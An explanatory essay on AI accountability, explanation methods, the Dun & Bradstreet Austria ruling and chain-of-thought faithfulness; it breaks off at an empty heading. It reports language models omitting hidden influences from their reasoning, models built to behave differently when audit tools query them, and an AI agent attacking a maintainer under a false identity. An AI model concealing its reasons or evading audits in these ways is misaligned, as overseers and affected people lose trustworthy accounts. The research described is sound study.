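# How explainability, transparency and auditing differ from accountability in AI governance

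## What it takes to hold someone accountable for one decision

In AI governance, accountability means that an organisation or person, called the actor, owes a forum an explanation and a justification of what it has done. The forum is a person or body that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. Banks, employers, welfare offices and immigration authorities use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that their staff use to decide. When someone demands accountability for such decisions, governments, companies and researchers often offer an explanation, transparency or an audit instead.

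An explanation describes how a system arrived at an output, for instance by listing the factors that lowered a credit score. Transparency means disclosing information about a system, procedure or decision to people outside the organisation, such as by publishing source code or telling job applicants that software sorts their applications. In an audit, someone other than the people who run a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that people often conflate these ideas, and that an independent evaluator can check a system against a standard whether or not it is transparent or explainable, although both qualities help.

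Specialists mix the terms up too. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) corrected two such errors after publication. It had credited a well-known paper with a definition of explainability when that paper was defining interpretability, and it had put explainability at the top of a taxonomy whose inventor had put interpretability there. Official documents also differ on what transparency means, as *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) shows. In the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, it includes access to source code. The US Department of Defense means openness that reduces the chance of misperception and accidents. The engineers' association IEEE wants the basis of a particular decision to be discoverable. An organisation that promises transparency could therefore be promising any of these, and only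 the IEEE's version concerns a single decision.

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of applications that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found writers treating accountability as interchangeable with related concepts. *LAAF* describes transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence" and explainability without accountability as "description without judgement".

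### A refused loan

An invented case makes the differences easier to follow. A lender computes a score for each applicant:

score = 310 + 0.1 × monthly income in euros − 40 × missed payments

The lender approves applicants who score 500 or more. One applicant has an income of 2,400 euros a month, and her file shows two missed payments. Her score is 310 + 240 − 80 = 470, so the lender refuses her. One of those missed payments belongs to another person. With correct data, she would have scored 310 + 240 − 40 = 510, and the lender would have approved the loan.

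### Actor, forum and consequences

Most writers on algorithms now borrow their definition of accountability from a study of the European Union, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a meaning narrow enough for a researcher to establish whether an official or agency was accountable at all. His definition has seven elements: (1) there is a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, (5) the forum can pose questions, (6) the forum can pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

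In the loan case, the lender is the actor. The forum could be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints). Usually the lender first informs the forum, then the two sides debate, and finally the forum judges. The lender's obligation to give an account may be formal, as in court, or informal, as at a press conference. Either way, the lender must give its account to a particular forum that can respond. Providing general information to the public does not qualify.

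That is why Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability. Freedom of information gives forums material, but nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) similarly described a chain in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), in which documentation and disclosure support independent evaluations, including audits, and the evaluations feed into consequences such as liability. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also treats accountability as the ultimate aim of transparency and explainability.

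Williams and colleagues argue that a duty to be transparent has no effect unless some body can hold an organisation to account for failing to meet it. This is compatible with the view that disclosure helps others hold the organisation to account. Without that accountability, an organisation can choose what its critics see.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens replies that being held to account differs from providing information without commitment because the actor could face a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one. He chose the broader word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries can secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone. He counts fines, civil remedies and a ruined public image as consequences, along with a forum's power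 to block or amend the actor's decision. That power probably matters most to someone who has been refused a loan.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, also holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, and finds the whole pattern in Magna Carta. Under clause 61, the barons of England elected twenty-five barons to serve as a forum. Four of them could take a grievance to the king and claim immediate redress, backed by the threat of armed force. Kun also reports the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's narrower position that the only sanction that belongs to accountability is the one for failing to answer or answering inadequately. On that view, a lender that gave an ombudsman a full and honest account of the refusal would have been accountable even if the refusal stood, which is too little for the applicant.

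Accountability under this definition concerns decisions already made. Bovens separates it from consultation, which comes before a decision, and from control, which also covers orders, laws and financial incentives. A regulator that approves a lender's scoring formula before launch is exercising control. It holds the lender to account when it later asks why the lender refused a particular applicant. The distinction is less clear in practice, because organisations that expect awkward questions adjust their policies in advance.

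### From officials to algorithms

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) applies Bovens's model to software. It reviews 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018 using the model's five elements: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the account and the consequences. The main difference with software is the number of actors. An algorithmic system includes both people and code, and developers, managers and users shape it at different stages, so several parties may owe accounts to several forums.

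Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, adopt this reading and stress that, in practice, the actor's information has to be good enough for the forum to deliberate on it and then impose consequences. Different forums, such as a court, an auditor, a group of professional peers or a member of the public, need different information. They want forums to be able to review individual decisions as well as the whole process, and they propose a record-keeping framework for this, which they call reviewability.

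When several actors contribute to a decision, outsiders cannot tell who did what, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. In the loan case, a software firm may have written the formula, a credit bureau may have supplied the payment history, and an employee may have signed the letter. Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold the person at the top to account, treat any member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. He considers the last morally the fairest. Courts and regulators, however, often hold the organisation to account, so that they don't have to work out which official did what. This is also the obvious choice for the applicant, because the lender is the one who can grant the loan.

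All of this requires an actor who can answer for the decision. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave no such actor, and that no effort within the arrangement can supply one. They derived 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human involvement). They found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its code. The agent used a made-up human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues relied on three public sources about a single system, so their test shows that an arrangement can leave no one to hold accountable,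 but not how often this happens. A lender is an easier case because it has a name and address and can be sued.

### Other uses of the word

Many people who write about AI mean something else by accountability. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, found that hardly any two commentators agreed on its meaning. Some equate accountability with moral justifiability in general. Others mean only that a system complies with existing law, or that people can trace how it performed. Some ascribe it to the people who build and deploy AI, and others to the systems. Because they rarely say which meaning they intend, they often misunderstand each other. The disagreement extends beyond AI. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of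 accountability.

Lechterman reduces the various senses of accountability to three. Forensic accountability concerns a particular event. Someone finds out who or what caused it, asks for a justification, and, if the justification is inadequate, sanctions the responsible party or demands redress. Agent accountability arises when one party delegates a task to another and then monitors the work, as an employer does with an employee. Accountability as a virtue is a standing disposition to welcome scrutiny and correct failures. People usually mean this third sense when they call on a company to be "more accountable".

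The World Bank answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and its critics can both be right about whether it is accountable. A lender may be in the same position. It can report faithfully to its shareholders, who have delegated the running of the business to its managers, while the applicant, who has delegated nothing, has nowhere to take her complaint.

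European data protection law uses the word "accountability" in another sense. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes whoever controls the processing of personal data responsible for complying with its principles and for being able to demonstrate that compliance. The controller must have proof ready even if no forum ever asks about a particular case.

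Some engineers treat accountability as a quality of the decision itself. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, counts a decision as accountable when it comes with its derivation, its unresolved assumptions, consistently applied policies and the conditions the result depends on. *FunnelAudit* (2026), on recommendation systems, instead treats accountability as a relationship, "not a property of an explanation alone", that needs an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority. A decision with its derivation attached is easier to check and to override. But even if the lender attached a perfect derivation to its refusal, the applicant would still have no loan if no one had the authority to overrule it.

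Accountability here means the relationship that Bovens describes, in Lechterman's forensic sense, which concerns a particular decision after it has been made. The actor is an organisation or a person, never the software.

### When a decision is reviewable

An organisation can be accountable for a system without being accountable for each thing the system does. The head of the lender might answer questions in parliament about automated credit scoring, and even resign over it, while no one looks again at a single refusal. A narrower test is necessary for single decisions. A decision is reviewable when an outsider can

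1. reconstruct what was decided, from which inputs, by which version of the system and by which person;
2. judge it against the standard then in force;
3. change the result or attach a consequence.

A forum needs to reconstruct a decision before judging it, because it should not have to take the actor's word for what happened. This is disputed. *Follow the Norm* (2026), which examines the reasons AI systems give for their choices, cites Bovens for the view that a forum judges the explanation it is given and not the internal processes behind it, so even a rationale produced after the event can serve. A forum does start with that explanation, but Bovens also lets it question whether the actor's information is adequate, which is hard to do with only the actor's own account. If a lender reports that an applicant missed two payments, the forum needs a way to check which payments they were and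 whether the applicant was the one who missed them.

The words "then in force" matter because applying a later threshold can hide an error. Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 500 to 520 some months after the refusal. With correct data the applicant scores 510, which was enough on the day of the decision. A reviewer who applied the new threshold would find that the applicant fails even with correct data, and might dismiss the error as harmless.

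Changing the result and attaching a consequence are different remedies, and the applicant may get one without the other. Cranefield and Oren adopt a list of four remedies from work on public services: redress, which corrects the error; sanctions on those responsible; compensation for harm; and guarantees that the failure will not recur. If a regulator fines the lender and leaves the refusal in place, the decision passes the test and the lender has a reason to clean up its data, but the applicant still has no loan. It therefore matters which of these powers a forum holds.

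This test may be too demanding for governing an institution over the years, where partial accountability may well be enough. Novelli and colleagues distinguish four goals of accountability (compliance, report, oversight and enforcement) and hold that a regime lacking one of them remains valid as a kind of surrogate. Voters punish politicians on scant information, and ombudsmen can achieve a good deal with recommendations alone. A single refusal leaves less room for such substitutes. A forum that cannot reconstruct the refusal cannot find the stray payment, and finding it makes no difference if the forum can neither change the result nor attach a consequence.

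The test also takes the standard as given. Lechterman argues that accountability serves mainly to verify compliance with norms settled by other means, and that it cannot determine which norms people should adopt. A reviewer can establish that the applicant should have scored 510 and order the lender to approve the loan. But whoever sets the lender's rules, or the laws that govern them, must decide whether a missed payment should lower a score by 40 points.

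## Explanations of a statistical model's output

A lender that refuses someone a loan can offer an explanation. Two kinds are common for statistical models, which turn data about a person into a score or prediction. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, or features. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. An explanation of either kind is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, but that is a different technique.

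### Feature attribution

An attribution needs a comparison. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant, who scored 470, with its average applicant, who earns 2,600 euros a month and has 0.5 missed payments. The formula gives the average applicant 310 + 260 − 20 = 550 points, which is 80 more. The lender then divides the 80 points between the two inputs:

| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Difference | Points per unit | Contribution |
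|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (euros) | 2,400 | 2,600 | −200 | 0.1 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | −40 | −60 |

The lender can now tell her that, compared with the average applicant, missed payments cost her three times as many points as income did.

This formula's score is easy to divide between the inputs because each adds or subtracts points regardless of the other. In more complex models the inputs interact. A short credit history, for instance, might count against only those applicants who also use most of their credit limit. Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle these interactions by averaging. Software starts with the comparison applicant's values, switches them one at a time to the refused applicant's, and records how much the score changes each time. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each input. *Conditional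 Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses this method to compare a refused applicant with applicants who passed, and the amounts add up exactly to the difference in score. The attribution therefore accounts for the whole difference, but the lender may still have compared her with the wrong person.

The popular tool SHAP estimates Shapley values against a set of reference data. LIME, the main alternative, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Applied to the lender's formula, LIME should recover about 0.1 points per euro and −40 points per missed payment. Engineers call both methods post hoc because they explain a finished model from the outside, without restricting how it is built.

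### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant was 30 points short of the 500 she needed. She would have scored 500 with 300 euros more income a month, or 510 with one fewer missed payment. The lender can tell her, truthfully and without disclosing the formula, that either change would have got her the loan.

For a complicated model, software searches for changes to the applicant's data that would result in approval, prioritizing versions closest to the original. Closeness has several reasonable definitions, such as the fewest inputs changed or the smallest total change, so a search can produce many different answers for one person.

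### What a faithful explanation leaves out

Both explanations of the refused loan are faithful, and anyone with the formula and the applicant's data could confirm them, but one of the two missed payments in her file was someone else's. For missed payments, the model received the number 2 and no information about where it came from, so −60 is the correct attribution whoever missed them. The counterfactual about missed payments could help her find the error, because if she remembers missing only one, she might ask about the other. She would still have to rely on her own memory and check her file, and if the lender mentions only the 300 euros, she has no particular reason to check.

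The explanation also doesn't show which version of the formula produced the refusal. Suppose the lender later cuts the penalty for a missed payment from 40 points to 30, and an employee uses the current version to generate the applicant's explanation. This version gives her a score of 310 + 240 − 60 = 490, so the employee tells her that 100 euros more a month would have been enough. That is correct under the new formula but not under the one used to refuse her. A reviewer could notice the mistake only by finding out which version the lender used on the day of the refusal.

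The applicant also doesn't learn whether anyone could have overridden her score. Perhaps a loan officer had the authority to approve her at 470 and didn't use it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study the reasons that US lenders must give refused applicants, and they deliberately consider only refusals made by a model and its threshold without human intervention. That is sensible for a study of models, but the loan officer may matter more than the formula to an applicant who wants the result changed.

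An explanation is also different from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision was acceptable under a rule or standard. A lender that deducted points from applicants for being women could explain this accurately, but the explanation would be evidence against the lender. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses a credit-scoring example to argue that the law should focus on justification instead of explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt takes a similar view of data protection law. However, the two are hard to separate entirely, because a reviewer needs some account of what happened before judging whether it was acceptable.

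### Several correct explanations of one refusal

The lender compared the applicant with the average, but it could have chosen any of the many applicants who only just passed. One might earn 2,700 euros and have two missed payments, which gives 310 + 270 − 80 = 500. Compared with this person, the refused applicant loses 30 points on income and none on missed payments. Another might earn 2,300 euros and have one missed payment, which gives 310 + 230 − 40 = 500. Compared with that person, she gains 10 points on income and loses 40 on missed payments.

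All of these attributions add up and are faithful to the formula. Yet her income counts against her in one and for her in another, and an attribution can leave out the missed payments entirely. A lender that suspected its payment data were unreliable would have a reason to prefer the attribution that leaves them out.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of comparison. A refusal notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone near the passing standard. The official commentary on the US rules lists, as one acceptable method, comparing the applicant with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that permits this, but they illustrated it with a much more favourable profile, at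 the 75th percentile of each input. Using an average would at least stop a lender from picking whichever borderline applicant suits it best.

Even after the comparison is settled, one must decide how to divide an effect that two inputs produce together. In an example from the same paper, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score (the logarithm of the odds of default), but only in combination. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the credit history and the credit use, because each triggers the 4 in half of the possible orders. A notice limited to two reasons therefore names the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the stated reasons would. If that figure was a reporting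 error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

This resembles the case of the stray missed payment, except that here the lender has followed a respectable procedure and isn't trying to hide anything. Ranking inputs by what would happen if each were corrected alone doesn't solve the problem in general. If a penalty applies when either of two inputs is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either input. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason to question the Shapley ranking but doesn't provide a rule to replace it.

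### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied whether such differences occur in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who used explanation tools in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it counting towards approval.

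The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. Two of the datasets concerned people: COMPAS, which contains records of US criminal defendants, and German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs compared with seven in COMPAS. It was severe on news text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but other methods, which work on single pixels, hardly agreed at all.

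When explanation methods disagreed, the data scientists had no settled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues reported that 86% of responses in a second study described arbitrary rules of thumb or no method at all, though this figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model.

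Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME measures how sensitive the score is near the applicant, and SHAP measures how she differs from a reference group, so both can be right even when their answers differ. Bordt and colleagues accept that methods measure different things, but see this as the problem, because the organisation giving the explanation can choose among them. They applied four attribution methods to a single model's prediction about one person. Of the model's 12 inputs, SHAP gave large weight to the first, while another method ranked the ninth highest. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

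Changing the model had a similar effect. Bordt and colleagues tested counterfactuals that worked for one model of the German Credit data on a second model that had reached the same decision about a typical applicant, and fewer than half still worked. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different. A lender choosing between two equally accurate models is therefore also choosing, perhaps without realising it, the explanations it will give the people it refuses.

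*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often, which lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but it is less useful to someone checking a particular refusal, because two methods can agree and both miss the input that mattered.

The problem persists in recent credit models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the inputs that SHAP and LIME ranked highest for a credit-risk model as a whole. Eight inputs appeared in both top tens, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. Rankings for a whole model don't show how far the methods would differ on one applicant, but order matters a good deal when a refusal notice has room for only a few reasons.

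Measures of an explanation's faithfulness to the model also disagree. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid tax bill, and an applicant has both. A notice that names only the bankruptcy passes the first test, because the bankruptcy alone leads to refusal. It fails the second, because the tax bill would still lead to refusal without the bankruptcy. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of these tests, and a third common one, can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. If a lender states that its explanations "scored well on faithfulness", an auditor therefore needs to know which test the lender used and why it suits refusal notices.

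### Flattering explanations

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as when a developer looks for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, where the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. A loan refusal is an adversarial setting because the applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision and the lender would rather not provide any.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest organisation could hide a model's discrimination from regulators, even if they could query the model and run the explanation tools themselves. The researchers built models that decided purely on race, using COMPAS and a dataset on crime in 1,994 US communities, and purely on gender, using German Credit. LIME and SHAP both query a model with altered copies of people's data, which often don't resemble real people's data.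 The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. The finished model discriminated against real people but based its decisions about the altered copies on something harmless, so the tools' explanations reflected the harmless behaviour.

When the discriminatory models used one harmless input as cover, LIME ranked that input first for every test record in the two crime datasets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and for 91% of those in German Credit. The disguise worked less consistently against SHAP, moving the top ranking away from race or gender in all test records for Communities and Crime, 84% for COMPAS and 85% for German Credit. When the researchers used two harmless inputs as cover, it worked in only 67% of records for COMPAS and 71% for Communities and Crime. The models disguised against SHAP also matched the original discriminatory ones on only 75% to 91% of real test records,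 depending on the dataset. Researchers are still looking for defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one.

Researchers built these extreme models to make a point, so the experiment is weak evidence about how common such deception is. But it shows that a regulator can run a standard tool correctly and still be misled. A simpler check would have caught these models by running them on records of real people and comparing the results for men and women, or for different races.

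Bordt and colleagues use that observation to argue against post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings generally. An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it at all, but an examiner who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly, without the explanation. They add that a complicated model's output has no single true reason for an explanation to reveal, and that a society unwilling to give companies this much discretion should require models that people can understand directly.

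The argument is convincing for discrimination, which shows up across many applicants, but less so for a single refusal. The applicant usually can't query the lender's model, so an explanation may be all she gets. If an examiner ran her file through the model again, it would return the same 470, because the file would still contain the other person's missed payment.

A lender can mislead an applicant without rigging its model, by choosing which true explanations to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work. Bob also knows that she would have succeeded had she been a man. He claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given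 her that one. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked when it isn't the top-ranked one under the rule the provider really uses.

They tested whether an auditor could detect this, using a standard dataset of adults' incomes and a provider who secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and its stated rule for choosing counterfactuals. When the rule was to keep the total change small, ten cases were enough to expose the selection. When the rule was to change as few inputs as possible, the first ten cases looked consistent with it, and the auditor had to check 100 cases to find 8 that revealed the selection. This rule makes detection harder because many explanations change the same number of inputs, so the provider can choose among them.

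Chance variation made detection harder still. The researchers ran the search from different random starting points, with and without the forbidden inputs, and compared the results in 100 pairs. In 25 of them, the search without those inputs produced explanations with fewer changes on average. An auditor who looked only at the quality of the explanations could easily have mistaken the dishonest provider for the better one.

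The refused loan contains such a tie. "300 euros more income" and "one missed payment fewer" each change one input, so a lender that promised to give the explanation with the fewest changes could give either, but only one directs the applicant to the error. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers fix their procedure in advance, including how to break ties, and make their explanations reproducible, instead of relying on auditors to detect selection afterwards. The lender could commit to reporting every single-input change that would have led to approval.

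### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

A dispute in Vienna tested what a person can demand when an explanation seems wrong. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in court papers, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK did so, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide it.

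Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to withhold further information. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it, but this was not enough for her to understand how the score came about.

That judgment became final, but it didn't specify what the company had to hand over. CK applied to the City of Vienna to have it enforced. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing new since the judgment. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information she had received, including the score, contradicted the outcome of the actual profiling. The information showed very good credit standing, but the profiling had led to the conclusion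 that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The court thought there were clear indications that the company's information was contrary to the facts.

The court appointed an expert to determine what CK would need. The expert's minimum list contained:

- the personal data that the company had processed to form each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
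- the value that the company had given her on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

With these, CK or someone helping her could recalculate the score. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was accurate. Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this demand more fully, as a list of at least 25 comparable cases with the people's identities left in. Such a list would make it difficult for a company to invent a formula afterwards to fit one customer's result. It would also expose other customers' personal data. This concerned the Vienna court, which referred the matter to the EU's highest court.

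Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General advising that court before it ruled, proposed that the information should be complete enough for a person to verify it and to check for an objective link between the method described and the result. He didn't think this required the company to disclose its algorithm, which most people couldn't understand. The company should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting in plain language, possibly with anonymised examples of similar cases.

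In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far a change in her data would have altered the result. On the contradictory scores, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the actual profile and why that differed from what it had told her.

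The ruling rejects the formula as an explanation, while the expert had considered it indispensable for verification. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different tasks. A counterfactual may be the best thing to send a customer, but nobody can recalculate a score from it. The Court of Justice also left the Advocate General's verification requirement out of its answer. It held that people's right to check whether their personal data are correct comes from a different part of the same GDPR article, the general right of access. For the refused loan applicant, that right is probably more valuable than the right to an explanation, because a copy of her file would show two missed payments and she could recognise that one wasn't hers.

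The Court ruled out both blanket refusal and automatic disclosure of trade secrets. A company that believes its information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes the ruling as giving the person neither the algorithm nor a formula she can't use. But the authority or court can now see the formula, which makes it harder for the company to present a flattering explanation as the real one.

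The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whom Bordt and colleagues quote, warned that the search for a right to an explanation could "nurture a new kind of transparency fallacy". Companies would produce explanations to satisfy the rules, but the people receiving them would be no better off.

The reasoning of the Court of Justice contains a reply. The GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view on a solely automated decision and to contest it, and the main purpose of the explanation is to let them use that right. A person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively, so the right to contest would lose much of its protective value. On this view an explanation is a necessary step towards holding the decider to account, at least where the affected person has to start the process herself. (The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to explanation.)

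The reply seems right but limited. An applicant who hears only "no" doesn't know whether to dispute her income, her payment history or the lender's rules. But this makes an explanation valuable for what follows it, and in CK's case very little had followed. More than five years passed between the judgment that she was owed meaningful information and the ruling on what that meant, and none of these proceedings concerned whether the operator should have given her the phone contract. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that the GDPR barely spells out how the right to contest should work, and suggests that it may be questionable for an organisation to automate decisions at all if it can't give people enough support to contest them.

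## Explanations of a language model's answer

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model. An employee gives the model the applicant's file, which includes bank statements, correspondence and staff notes. The model recommends refusing the loan, then writes a paragraph of reasons. With the formula, a separate calculation divided the score among the inputs, and anyone who had the formula could check it. Here the same system produces both the recommendation and the reasons. It generates text in small pieces, each depending on the text so far, and it produces "her payment history is weak" the same way it produces "refuse". The reasons may therefore not describe what led to the recommendation.

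Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users can also ask a model for a rationale after it has answered, and researchers can study the computation inside the model. Unlike a rationale written afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model generates the answer partly from that text. But the model also uses the rest of its input. If it is asked for a recommendation based on a case file, for example, a staff note in the file could change the recommendation without appearing anywhere in the chain of thought.

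### Planted hints

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which it does.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length wasn't a sign of completeness. Anthropic also tested reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful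 outputs. When this training made models rely on hints more, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that came from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that presented the option as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. The last two kinds are more likely to appear in a lender's files, as a colleague's opinion or an earlier refusal.

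These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. When Young scored the same answers with a second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. For one model it rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, and a lender could quote either figure.

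A customer would usually see only the final answer, which is even less informative than the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A refusal letter copied from such a model's answer would omit an influence that was recorded in the chain of thought.

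### Influences from retrieved documents

Exam questions with hints differ from office work, where a model might search a customer's emails before it writes anything. In a test closer to office work, described in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer that preference.

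The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference at all. In all 15 models, the chain of thought stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when identical wording came from the user's message. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

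A low reporting rate matters little if a model rarely follows the preference in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore combined the two:

unreported adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers with reported tailoring)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference, and it reports tailoring in 60% of those, unreported adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. Every model also did worse on this measure with documents from tools, by 3 to 21 points. Some answers would have matched the preference by chance, so the measure probably overstates the hidden influence.

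Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models reported less about the user's message, rather than more about the documents. A lender that adds "cite your sources" to its instructions can't assume that this makes the explanations more complete.

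### Incomplete and false accounts

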